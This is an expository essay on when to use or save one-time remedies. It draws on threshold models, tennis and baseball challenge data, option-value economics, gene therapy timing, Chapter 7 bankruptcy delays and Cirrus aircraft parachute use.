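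Paulson and Griffin would prefer a model that gives the best date for using the resource, and call the threshold an "immeasurable quantity". For most one-time remedies, though, the holder can't know when serious trouble will arrive. A threshold lets the holder decide whether to use the remedy when trouble does arrive.

### Several remedies in hand

An agent with two remedies loses less by using one than an agent with only one does, because it still has the other. Its loss is the value of entering the next occasion with two remedies minus the value of entering it with one.

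Return to the six rolls, with two remedies and at most one use per roll. After the first roll, five remain, and over those five rolls two remedies are worth 9.43 and one is worth 5.13. Using one on the first roll therefore gives up 4.30, and a 5 is enough. The full comparison is:

| Roll | Given up, with one remedy | Use it on | Given up, with two remedies | Use one on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | 6 | 4.30 | 5 or more |
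| 2 | 4.94 | 5 or more | 3.97 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 4.67 | 5 or more | 3.50 | 4 or more |
| 4 | 4.25 | 5 or more | 2.75 | 3 or more |
| 5 | 3.50 | 4 or more | 0 | anything |
| 6 | 0 | anything | 0 | anything |

A holder who still has two remedies on the fifth roll should use one even if the roll is a 1, because only one can be used on the sixth. Over all six rolls, one remedy is worth 5.27 and two are worth 9.83, so the second adds 4.56.

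### Tennis challenges

Professional tennis offers a real test of this theory. Players can challenge a call that the ball was in or out, and a camera system then makes the ruling. In most of the tournaments studied in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012), each player could make two failed challenges per set, and successful ones did not count toward this limit.

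A player who challenges can fail, so the decision also depends on the chance of success, *q*. If a successful challenge gains *G* and a failed one costs *L* in lost future opportunities, the player should challenge when

qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (G + L).

This is the rule from the open-ended model in another form. The chance of keeping the challenge after using it is the chance that it succeeds.

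Abramitzky and colleagues collected umpires' records from 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008 and used 2,008 challenges in their main analysis. They had no data on the calls that players let stand, so they treated a high success rate as a sign of caution, because a player who raises his threshold challenges only when he is more confident.

The players were cautious at the right times. They won 56% of their challenges when one player led a game 40–0 and the point mattered little, but only 33% at 40–40. They won 27% in tiebreaks, the short deciding games at the end of close sets, compared with 39% in regular games. Success rates were also about 5 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the statistical model, when a player had two challenges left than when he had one. The theory predicts this, because losing one of two challenges matters less than losing the last one.

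To measure how close the players came to the best policy, Abramitzky and colleagues had to assume how often players face a close call and how sure they usually are. Under their main assumptions, the right to challenge raised a player's chance of winning the match by 1.55 percentage points, and the best policy would have raised it by 1.60. Players got about 97% of the available benefit, although they challenged too rarely. If they had challenged equally often but picked close calls at random, they would have got about 75%.

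The 97% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the average chance of success across all close calls, which Abramitzky and colleagues estimated at 29.5% from only 37 challenges. Players made those challenges when the set would otherwise have ended, so they had no reason to save them. If the average is 25% instead, players got 89% of the benefit, and if it is 35%, they got 99.9%. Players challenged too little in every version of the calculation, so that finding is more certain than the estimate of how much benefit they lost.

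Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that professionals hold back because failed challenges are embarrassing and can look unsporting. Players who were ahead in the match had higher success rates. In theory, leaders have no reason to be choosier, because a point matters about equally to both players, but a wish to look sporting might make them so. If a player cares about embarrassment, it should count as part of the stakes, and some apparent hoarding is reasonable. An AI agent has no such reason to hold back unless the remedy's holder shares the concern.

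### Baseball challenges

The baseball data are better because they include the calls that players did not challenge. To calculate how much a team gives up when it loses a challenge, Pipping-Gamón and colleagues followed each team's calls through the first half of the 2026 season and recorded how often each game situation led to each of the others. A game has no fixed last call, so they started by valuing all future challenges at zero and recalculated until the values stopped changing.

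Players don't see the tracking data, so the model treats a player's impression of a pitch as its true position plus a random error, typically about 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for the fielding side. It combines this impression with how far such calls usually are from the edge of the zone to estimate the chance that the call is wrong. The policy then compares that chance with the threshold.

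In the first inning, a challenge that would gain 0.10 runs requires 47% confidence with two challenges left and 61% with one, which implies that a failed challenge loses about 0.09 runs in the first case and 0.16 in the second. A call can be worth challenging at 10% confidence if the gain is large, as with Starling Marte's. A successful challenge can also be a mistake. With two outs and nobody on base, Nathaniel Lowe of the Reds successfully challenged the first pitch he saw. The correction gained only 0.032 runs, while a failure would have lost 0.085, so he needed to be 73% sure. By the study's estimate, fewer than 1% of the impressions he could have had of that pitch would have justified the challenge.

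Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, publishes a simpler rule. Its *ABS Metrics Documentation* always values a lost challenge at 0.2 runs, so a player who could gain 0.3 runs needs to be 40% sure. That is higher than either first-inning value implied by the thresholds above. For a gain of 0.10 runs, the rule requires 67% confidence whether the team has one challenge left or two, and even in the ninth inning, when there is little left to save for. A player who followed it would use too few challenges, especially late in the game.

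In the later games, the players' corrections were worth 84% as much as the best policy's. Batters fell further short of the policy than fielders did. They recovered 0.181 runs a game compared with the policy's 0.243, while fielders recovered 0.271 compared with 0.293. These splits are approximate because a team's batters and fielders share the same challenges, so a batter's caution may save one for the catcher.

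Catchers also had the highest success rate. Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. In tennis, Abramitzky and colleagues could treat a higher success rate as a sign of caution because they assumed that players saw equally well in every situation. That assumption would be wrong for catchers and batters, because catchers appear to judge pitches more accurately. Catchers also recover more of the available value, so their higher success rate is not evidence of hoarding.

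Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that batters succeeded more often. If batters had merely started challenging calls they were less sure about, their success rate should have fallen. Perhaps they had become better at judging the strike zone, or faced a different mix of calls.

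It is less clear whether players save their last challenge as they should in theory. Lee and colleagues examined 146,725 chances to challenge, of which players took 7,381. They compared calls that looked equally likely to be wrong from the information available at the time. Teams with one challenge left challenged about as often as teams with two. The exception was calls that were very likely to be wrong, which teams with two challenged somewhat more often. Part-season figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* suggest a stronger effect. In the first inning, teams with two challenges left won 60% of the challenges they made, and teams with one won 81%. In the ninth, they won 36% and 46%. But few teams are down to one challenge in the first inning, and the calls they faced may have differed, so Lee and colleagues' comparison is more reliable.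 Both sources suggest that players do some saving, but probably less than the gap between 47% and 61% would justify.

The estimate that players fell 16% short of the best policy has limitations. It measures runs rather than wins, and a run matters more in a tied game than when a team leads by eight, so a player who saves a challenge for a close finish may be acting sensibly and still look too cautious. The policy also depends on the accuracy of the eyesight model behind it. The study gives a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.103 runs for the average gain of 0.084 runs a game, but this reflects variation between games, not uncertainty in the model.

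Players also lost less from bad timing than from misjudging pitches. With perfect knowledge of where each pitch crossed the plate, teams would have recovered 1.347 runs a game, compared with 0.536 under the best policy for players with imperfect eyesight. That difference is almost ten times what they would gain by timing their challenges better.

### When nobody knows how serious future troubles will be

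Axelrod and Iliev's first assumption is that the holder knows how likely each level of stakes is. If the holder doesn't, the threshold can be badly wrong. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues could estimate future stakes from more than 200,000 calls, but someone deciding whether to use a penalty waiver may have only one or two late returns to go on.

Suppose the persistence and the discount factor are both 0.9, and using the remedy always destroys it. A holder who has the skewed die but thinks it is the ordinary one will use the remedy on any stakes of 4 or more. The remedy is then worth 13.7, about a fifth less than the 17.4 it is worth under the best policy. A holder who has the ordinary die but thinks it is the skewed one will wait for stakes of at least 16. The ordinary die only goes up to 6, so they never use the remedy and it is worth nothing to them. In this example, exaggerating future dangers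 loses more value than underestimating them, although it may feel more prudent.

Waiting may teach the holder something about the odds, but for the rarest dangers it can take a very long time. Suppose the remedy is certain to last, and an ordinary die roll sets the stakes on each occasion, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster with stakes of 1,000. The best policy is to save the remedy for the disaster, even when the roll is a 6. Without the possibility of disaster, a 5 would be enough to justify using it. Saving the remedy on a 6 is best only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,500, but 100 past occasions would usually include no disasters whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

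A holder who knows only the average and maximum stakes can still decide some cases. If use always destroys the remedy, the remedy can't be worth more than the maximum stakes. It must be worth at least the average, because the holder could use it on the next occasion whatever the stakes. The threshold therefore lies between *wP* times the average and *wP* times the maximum. For the ordinary die, with both factors at 0.9, this range is 2.8 to 4.9. The holder should save the remedy on a 1 or 2 and use it on a 5 or 6, and needs to know more about the odds only for a 3 or 4.

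This works well for a bank's refund of one late fee a year, since the bank's terms state the largest fee it can charge. It is much less useful for an emergency stop, where the worst case may be thousands of times more serious than the average and the two limits are so far apart that they settle only extreme cases.

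## Valuing the information that waiting brings

The thresholds so far assume that the holder knows what is at stake now and is unsure only about later occasions. Often the present stakes are uncertain too, and waiting would make them clearer. For instance, a debtor considering Breathing Space may hear next week about a job that would make it unnecessary.

Suppose that using a remedy now would gain either 100 or 20, with equal probability, which is 60 on average. The holder could also keep it for a later problem, where it would gain 50. Since 60 is more than 50, using it now looks right. But suppose that the holder will know in a week which gain to expect, and can still use the remedy then. If the gain is 100, they use it. If it is 20, they keep the remedy for the later problem. Waiting is therefore worth

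0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75,

which is 15 more than using it now.

The whole 15 comes from the bad case, where the holder switches from a use worth 20 to one worth 50. Good news adds nothing, because the holder would have used the remedy anyway. If the bad case were worth 55 instead of 20, the holder would use the remedy either way, so waiting for the news would be pointless.

### Why an irreversible choice costs more when news is coming

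Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that building on wild land gives up the chance to act on later information. The French economist Claude Henry made much the same argument that year. A planner who preserves the land can still build on it next year, knowing more, but one who builds cannot restore it. Building may come out slightly ahead in a simple comparison of expected benefits, but that comparison leaves out the lost chance to use what the planner learns later.

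Economists call the value of that chance the quasi-option value, or often just the option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that it is never negative, since a planner can ignore the news and act as they would have without it. The result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk. The holder in the example cares only about the average gain and still does better by waiting.

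### Separating learning from delay

In that example, waiting a week lost nothing. Suppose instead that the remedy's persistence over the week is 90%. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, whereas waiting without learning anything would be worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The delay loses 6 and the learning gains 13.5, so waiting is still better than using the remedy now by 7.5.

If persistence is only 75%, waiting loses 15 through delay and gains 11.25 through learning. The holder should use the remedy now, even though the information has value. The two choices have equal value when persistence is 80%.

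Economists disagreed for years about which of these amounts to call the option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook on investment used the term for the net gain from waiting, and Fisher argued that this was equivalent to the older concept. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) shows that the two differ, because the net gain includes one part from new information and another from postponement.

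*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the difference with the textbook's factory example. An investor can spend 1,600 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to 300 or 100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600, committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. Learning the price before deciding therefore adds 227 and the delay loses 55, so waiting is worth 173 more than building now (figures are rounded).

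Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, find that the two measures can agree when the investor would have waited even without expecting to learn anything. In the factory example, the investor would otherwise have built at once, so the delay is a loss. An assistant that counted the full 227 would overstate the case for waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, suggests using the net figure to make the decision and the separate figures to show the trade-offs. This is also a sensible way to advise a holder.

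### How good the information has to be

News is rarely as reliable as in the example. Suppose the report arriving next week is right only 80% of the time. After a good report, using the remedy is worth 84 on average. After a bad one, it is worth only 36, so the holder keeps the remedy for the use worth 50. Waiting is now worth 67, and the information adds 7 instead of 15. If the report is right less than 62.5% of the time, it adds nothing, because using the remedy would be worth more than 50 even after a bad report.

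There are few empirical estimates of how much such information is worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two with different results. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa estimated that, to give up a year in which to learn more, they would need compensation of over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the clean-up.

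### The real-options trigger

Real-options theory covers cases where news keeps arriving, rather than arriving once as in these examples. It treats an irreversible investment like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, consider a project whose benefit rises and falls unpredictably, much as a share price does. The investor can pay a fixed cost at any time to receive the benefit. A common rule is to invest as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost, but they show that the investor should usually wait until it reaches a higher trigger. In the form given by Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*,

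trigger = b / (b − 1) × cost.

The number *b* depends on the interest rate *r*, the payout rate *δ* and the volatility *σ*. The payout rate is the income the investor misses each year by not having invested, as a share of the benefit. The volatility is the standard deviation of the benefit's yearly percentage changes. Then *b* is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0,

which is

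b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

With interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%, *b* is ½ + √2.25 = 2. The trigger is then 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost.

To see why, suppose a project's benefit and cost are both 1 today. Under the common rule, the project is worth nothing. If the investor waits for the benefit to reach *X*, the net gain will be *X* − 1, but with these rates the delay multiplies its expected value by 1/*X*². Waiting for a benefit of 1.5 is worth 0.22, waiting for 2 is worth 0.25, and waiting for 3 is worth 0.22. Choosing *X* involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold for the die.

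The quantities translate as follows:

| In the investment model | For a one-time remedy |
|---|---|
| Benefit | What the remedy would gain on the present problem if used now |
| Cost | Fees, effort and side effects, plus any other use the holder gives up |
| Volatility | How much the estimated benefit tends to change in a year |
| Interest rate | How much less a gain counts for each year of delay |
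| Payout rate | What the holder misses each year by not having used the remedy |
| Risk that the benefit drops to zero | The chance of losing the unused remedy, which is 1 minus its persistence |
| Trigger | The benefit at which the stakes reach the threshold |

In McDonald and Siegel's model too, a risk of losing everything has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the holder in the 4% example also has a 10% chance each year of losing the remedy, the trigger falls from 2 times the cost to about 1.46 times. The trigger is lower still when the benefit is shrinking quickly. In one of McDonald and Siegel's calculations, it is only 4% above the cost for a benefit expected to decline by 25% a year.

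### Where the analogy breaks

A company can often estimate volatility from share or commodity prices, but a last appeal has no market price to estimate it from. The trigger depends heavily on this estimate. With interest and payout rates still at 4%, the trigger is 1.42 times the cost if volatility is 10%, and 2.76 times if it is 30%. A holder who knows only that volatility is somewhere in that range therefore learns little from the formula.

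The model also assumes that the investor can act at any moment and that the benefit changes gradually. But a taxpayer may have two late returns in ten years, one trivial and one serious, with nothing to watch in between. Other problems flare up and then return to their usual level. For these, Dixit and colleagues show that the benefit worth waiting for is no longer a constant multiple of the cost.

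Deadlines are the most serious difficulty, because the formula assumes that the option lasts forever. McDonald and Siegel note that there is usually no formula when the option has a known expiry date, although a computer can approximate the answer. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (2018), which models the search for commodity reserves, finds that the value of waiting to learn is high at first and shrinks towards expiry, as less time remains to learn. On the last day, the trigger equals the cost, so an assistant that still required an appeal's benefit to be twice its cost would be recommending hoarding.

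For most one-time remedies, then, it is safer to list the possible news and work out the best response to each, as in the comparison of 75 with 60. The formula is still useful for checking which way to adjust. For example, more volatility is a reason to wait longer.

### One-time gene therapy

Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells. The immune system then makes antibodies to the virus, and these can last for years and block a second dose. They may also block a newer product that uses a similar virus, so a patient who takes today's treatment could be giving up a better one. While a patient waits, doctors keep following the people treated earlier and learn how long the effect lasts.

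Consider someone with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly but who can manage with regular medicine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that today's gene therapy would gain 6 over continuing with that medicine. In three years there is a 40% chance that a better product, with a gain of 10, will have proved itself. If not, today's product will still be on offer. There is also a 10% chance that the patient will catch a similar virus naturally and develop antibodies that rule out both. Waiting is worth

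0.9 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6) = 6.84,

less any lasting harm during the three years. The patient should therefore wait only if that harm, such as joint damage from bleeding, comes to less than 0.84. If the chance of a better product is 60%, the limit rises to 1.56.

For a baby with severe spinal muscular atrophy, however, the harm from waiting would probably outweigh any improvement in the product, because the disease destroys nerve cells that no later treatment can replace.

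Researchers are also looking for ways to remove the antibodies or keep them from blocking a second dose. If they succeed, patients who take the current product could still take a later one, so they would lose most of their reason to wait. A patient who thinks this is likely has more reason to accept treatment now.

### When the argument for waiting fails

The OECD's chapter points out that waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. "More information would help" is therefore a poor reason for an agent to save a remedy. The agent should be able to say what information it expects, when it will arrive, and which result would change the decision.

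Sometimes the only way to learn what a remedy does is to use it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. Without that assumption, the value of learning can favour acting sooner. Suppose a holder has two identical, untested remedies. Used on a present problem, each would gain either 70 or 20. The two results are equally likely, and both remedies would give the same one. Each would gain 50 if saved for a later problem, so saving both is worth 100. Trying one gains 45 on average. The holder can then use the other now if the first gained 70, or save it if the first gained 20, which is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 on average. The total is 105, so the holder should try one, even though the first remedy is expected to gain less than if it were saved. With only one remedy, the holder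 would learn the result too late to use it, though the information might help other people.

Delay can be irreversible too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government cannot recover the money it commits to cutting emissions, but waiting allows warming that it cannot reverse. The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck have both analysed these opposing irreversibilities, and which one matters more depends on their sizes. In the opening example, suppose that a week's delay does lasting damage whenever the problem is the serious kind. If the damage is 20, waiting is worth 65, still better than using the remedy now. At 30, the two options are equal, and above that the holder should use the remedy immediately.

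The argument is also less general when the choice is how much of a limited stock to use. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information does not always justify using less now. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) shows that it does so for every kind of information only under a restricted class of preferences. So an agent rationing a stock of medicine can't assume that expected news is a reason to hold more back, though it usually could with a single dose.

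### Paying to keep a way back

An agent can also pay to keep an option open. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate when this is worthwhile for a language agent that works from saved notes. Notes leave things out, so the agent may want a route back to the original records. Keeping the route has an upfront cost, *c*₀, and using it has a further cost, *c*. The agent decides whether to use it after seeing the later task, when it can estimate the gain, *G*. The route is worth

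E[max(G − c, 0)] − c₀,

where E stands for the expected value. The maximum appears because the agent can leave the records unread whenever reading would cost more than it gains.

In their worked example, an agent is responsible for three linked projects. Its notes record whether the first is finished, but not whether the second has a valid audit receipt. The third can go ahead only if both conditions hold. Getting all three decisions wrong counts as a loss of 1, and it is easiest to follow the sums in thirty-seconds of that. Keeping a route to the receipt costs 1 and reading it costs 8. If the first project is finished, reading gains 12, because the receipt then settles the third project as well as the second. If the first is unfinished, reading gains only 4. The two cases are equally likely, so the route is worth

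0.5 × (12 − 8) − 1 = 1,

or 1/32 in the original units. An agent that read the receipt every time would lose 1 compared with having no route at all.

The result also depends on how likely the records are to be readable. If an attempt to read them fails more than one time in six, the route is not worth keeping. But an agent that has already paid the upfront cost should try to read the receipt when the first project is finished, as long as the chance of failure is below one in three, because that cost is spent either way.

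This is similar to the case of the taxpayer who keeps a doctor's letter in case a second penalty arrives. In both examples, discarding the evidence is the irreversible act, and the person or agent who does it may not notice that they are giving up an option.

Lin and colleagues proved their formula and checked it on small exact models, but have not tested whether agents that follow it do better. Their experiments tested a simpler policy of retrieving records for every question. On one set of questions about long chat histories, this raised a DeepSeek model's score from 0.388 with notes alone to 0.598. On a second set, about users' changing preferences, the score rose only from 0.581 to 0.596, which could be due to chance.

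## Recognising that a remedy has been saved too long

A holder who decides to wait for information has to keep reviewing that decision, because waiting can become a mistake even if it was sensible at first. Saving loses value in four main ways, each with a sign that an assistant can watch for:

| How saving loses value | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline passes | A pensioner misses the 12-month limit for withdrawing a claim | The time left is close to the time that preparation takes |
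| The remedy repairs less | A debtor files for bankruptcy after selling most of what they own | Each new estimate of the gain is lower than the last |
| The conditions for using it disappear | An aircraft sinks below the height at which its parachute works | The margin above a limit keeps shrinking |
| The holder pays heavily to avoid using it | A debtor skips medical care to keep paying creditors | Another month of avoidance costs more than another month of waiting could gain |

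### When the effect falls every month

A gradual loss of effect is easy to miss because no single day makes much difference. Return to the remedy that is equally likely to gain 100 or 20 if used now, or 60 on average, and would gain 50 if kept for a later problem. Suppose that the gain on the present problem falls by 5 for each month of delay, and that the holder will learn which gain to expect in *n* months. Waiting, and keeping the remedy if the news is bad, is then worth

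0.5 × (100 − 5n) + 0.5 × 50 = 75 − 2.5n.

Acting now is worth 60 and waiting three months for the news is worth 67.5, so the holder should wait. Waiting six months is also worth 60, so if the news will take longer than that, the holder should use the remedy at once.

But news is often late. Suppose three months pass and the holder hears only that the answer will take another three. Using the remedy now would gain 45 on average, and keeping it for the later problem would gain 50, but waiting again is best, at 60. If the answer is late a second time, waiting another three months is worth 52.5, still slightly better than 50. After a third delay, waiting is pointless because even good news would come too late to gain more than 40. The holder ends up with 50, having started with a choice worth 60, although every extension looked reasonable at the time.

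The mistake was assuming the news would arrive by the first expected date. Waiting three months is worth 67.5 if the news arrives and 50 if it doesn't, so the holder should wait only if they are at least 57% sure of hearing on time. An assistant should record when it expects the news and, if that date passes without any, trust the next date less.

### Chapter 7 bankruptcy

People can use personal bankruptcy in the United States too early as well as too late. Under Chapter 7, the most common form, a debtor gives up any property that the law does not protect, and the court cancels most unsecured debts, such as credit card balances and medical bills. This cancellation, called a discharge, usually takes four to six months. Filing immediately stops most collection, including deductions from wages.

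Someone who receives a Chapter 7 discharge cannot get another in a case filed within eight years of the first. After four years they can turn to Chapter 13, but that requires three to five years of repayments. Only about a third of Chapter 13 cases have historically ended in a discharge, according to *Life in the Sweatbox* (Foohey, Lawless and colleagues, 2018).

A Chapter 7 discharge covers only debts from before the filing, so it can make sense to wait if more are coming. Suppose a patient owes $30,000 for treatment, and the hospital is taking $800 a month from their wages. Ignoring interest, waiting six months means paying $4,800 towards debt that filing now would cancel. If the patient is certain to need a $50,000 operation in that time, they should wait, because filing now would leave them with the new bill and no second discharge for eight years. If the chance is only 5%, waiting gains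 $2,500 on average and loses $4,800, so they should file now. The two choices are equal when the chance is 9.6%.

### Why so few households file

White (1998), in *Why Don't More Households File for Bankruptcy?*, calculated that at least 15% of American households would benefit financially from filing for bankruptcy, while about 1% filed each year. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 15% is a snapshot and the 1% is a yearly rate. About one in ten Americans has filed at some point in adult life, according to Foohey (2022), in *Bankruptcy as Social Safety Net*. White's calculation also left out drawbacks of filing such as legal fees, stigma and difficulty borrowing afterwards.

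White offers two explanations for the gap. Creditors don't always try to collect, so some debtors can stop paying without filing. Others gain more by keeping the option to file later than by filing now. That option is worth most to households whose wealth varies a lot, and in states that let bankrupt people keep more of their property.

Zhu, Mikhed and Scholnick (2019), in *Personal Bankruptcy as a Real Option*, developed the second explanation by modelling a household that decides, from age 21 to 80, how much to save and borrow and whether to file for bankruptcy. They fitted the model to bankruptcy records from Canada, where the law allows two automatic discharges. Although the model left out shame and mistakes, only a small fraction of simulated households with more debts than assets filed, because the others were keeping bankruptcy as insurance against something worse. The model also reproduced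 the way filing rates rise and then fall with age.

A low filing rate is therefore not enough to show that people are hoarding. But the model's good fit doesn't show why real households wait, because Zhu and colleagues chose its parameters to match the filing data, and shame could also produce low rates.

### Years of struggling first

Foohey and colleagues surveyed people from a random national sample of 3,200 bankruptcy cases filed from 2013 to 2016 and received 910 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 28%. Two-thirds of respondents said they had seriously struggled with their debts for more than two years before filing, and 30% for at least five. The average was 3.1 years, up from 2.3 in a similar survey in 2007. The "sweatbox" in the paper's title is this period before filing, when lenders can profit from interest and late fees.

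People who struggled for more than two years were in worse condition when they filed:

| | Struggled over two years | Struggled for less |
|---|---|---|
| Median assets | $28,036 | $51,610 |
| Median unsecured debts | $44,227 | $34,848 |
| Median monthly income | $2,524 | $2,517 |
| Faced a collection lawsuit | 50% | 36% |
| Sold a house to make ends meet | 11.5% | 5% |
| Went without medical attention | 60% | 47% |
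| Went without food | 32% | 24% |

Foohey and colleagues conclude that the long strugglers would have benefited from filing months or years earlier. This is plausible for many of them. Their median unsecured debt was over 17 times their median monthly income, and few people can repay that much while paying rent and buying food. But the survey questioned people only once, after they had filed, so it can't establish how much of the damage came from waiting. The researchers acknowledge that the long strugglers may have been poorer to begin with.

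The survey also leaves out everyone who struggled for two years, found a better job and paid their debts without filing for bankruptcy. If waiting worked for half the people who tried it, a survey of bankrupt people would reach only the other half, and waiting would look like a mistake. To find the right moment to file, researchers would have to follow people from the time their debts became serious, whether or not they later filed.

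Even without such a study, an assistant can ask a debtor what they are waiting for. White's argument supports waiting if the debtor has an unstable income or a large bill ahead, but much less so if they have a steady income, no new bills coming and debts they can't repay. The assistant should also ask what the debtor has given up to keep paying. Emptying a retirement account is a particularly bad sign, because bankruptcy law generally protects these accounts and a court might have cancelled the debts the money was used to pay.

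Some people delay because they can't afford to file. Lawyers in the sample charged an average of $1,224 for a Chapter 7 case. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which tax rebates increased bankruptcies, apparently because people could finally pay the fees. Others are ashamed. Seven in ten of the long strugglers said they felt ashamed when they filed. For these debtors, help with fees or a conversation about shame may matter more than recalculating the threshold.

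### Parachutes for whole aircraft

Small aircraft made by Cirrus carry a rocket-fired parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground. The pilot can fire it only once, and doing so gives up control of the landing and may wreck the plane. But there is little reason to save it during an emergency, since a worse emergency later in the same flight is very unlikely. The main danger is waiting until the parachute no longer works.

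*How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, gives limits for deploying the plane's parachute: a maximum speed of 133 to 140 knots, depending on the model, and a minimum height of 400 feet in level flight or 920 feet in a spin. A plane at 2,000 feet that is sinking by 1,000 feet a minute reaches 500 feet in 90 seconds. A pilot who spends that time trying to restart the engine can lose the chance to use the parachute without deciding against it.

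Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson (2017), in *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident*, examined 268 accidents from 2001 to 2016. People died in 8 of the 57 accidents in which someone deployed the parachute (14%) and in 82 of the 211 in which nobody did (39%). After adjustment for weather, terrain, phase of flight, cause and the pilot's age, the odds of a death were 13 times higher without deployment, and the probability was about 3 times as high. Six of the eight fatal deployments appear to have happened at too low an altitude and one at too high a speed. The other followed a mid-air collision and fire.

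*Social Acceptance of Increased Usage of the Ballistic Parachute System* (Kirby, 2020) separates US accidents by whether the plane was above 500 feet, which Kirby took to be the minimum height for the parachute to work. Above that height, people died in 2 of 51 accidents with deployment and 33 of 52 without. Below it, they died in 5 of 9 with deployment and 46 of 178 without. The paper's table and text differ by one case. Kirby had no reliable data on speed, so the planes may have been flying too fast in some deployments he counted as within the parachute's limits.

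These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of deploying at a safe height. If an engine fails and the pilot glides to an airport without damage, it usually doesn't count as an accident, so the records leave out many emergencies that ended well without the parachute.

At low heights, the comparison is instead biased against the parachute. The accidents without deployment include many minor mishaps on the runway, while pilots who fired the parachute were often already in desperate trouble. Their high death rate is therefore not a reason to give up on the parachute after waiting too long. AOPA mentions successful deployments as low as 444 feet in a descent and as fast as 187 knots.

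Whether a parachute deployment succeeds can depend on more than height and speed. In February 2026, two people died in northern England after a deployment close to power lines. In *CAPS Event #170*, an entry in its log, the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association (COPA) notes only that the lines may have affected their chances. By August, the log had reached 177 events, 151 of which COPA counted as saves. *CAPS Event #177* describes a pilot in Brazil who fired the parachute at about 1,500 feet with the engine in flames, and survived.

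### Training pilots to use it sooner

For years, many pilots treated the parachute as a last resort. In 2012, Cirrus and COPA changed the training to present it as a primary safety tool. Pilots learned to decide before take-off when they would use it, and to call out during the climb when the plane was high enough for the parachute to work. COPA's slogan was "Pull early, pull often", and its members made a point of applauding pilots who fired the parachute rather than second-guessing them.

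By Kirby's count, pilots deployed the parachute in 37% of accidents where the plane was high enough to use it before 2013, and in 77% from 2013 on. AOPA reports that fatal Cirrus accidents fell from 16 in 2011 to 3 in 2014, even though the planes flew more hours. The training also covered other skills, and widely shared videos of successful landings may have persuaded some pilots, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new attitude to the parachute.

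In Kirby's analysis, the odds that a pilot deployed it were 2.9 times lower when the pilot had caused the emergency than when something mechanical had failed. He suggests that these pilots need more training in recognising that they are in danger. An engine failure is obvious, but a pilot who gradually becomes disoriented in cloud may not notice when the flight becomes an emergency. Embarrassment could also make pilots less likely to deploy it, and accident records don't show which explanation is right.

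Deciding in advance is useful whenever the conditions for a remedy can disappear before the holder has time to think. It can also help with slower problems. A debtor might decide in January to see a bankruptcy lawyer if they have no job by June, or as soon as a creditor starts taking money from their wages. By June they may be too tired or ashamed to make that decision from scratch.

### Why people leave special things unused

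People also put off using things when no danger or shame is involved. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people pastry shop vouchers that expired after either three weeks or two months. Of those with three weeks, 31% used the voucher, compared with 6% of those with two months, even though the two-month group had been more confident that they would. The longer deadline gave them more reason to think they could go later.

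Saving something can also make it seem more valuable. In *How Nonconsumption Can Turn Ordinary Items into Perceived Treasures* (2021), Jacqueline Rifkin and Jonah Berger found that people who passed up a chance to use an ordinary item came to see it as more special and became less willing to use it. Someone who doesn't open a bottle of wine tonight may start to think it should be kept for a better occasion, and then find that the next occasion isn't good enough.

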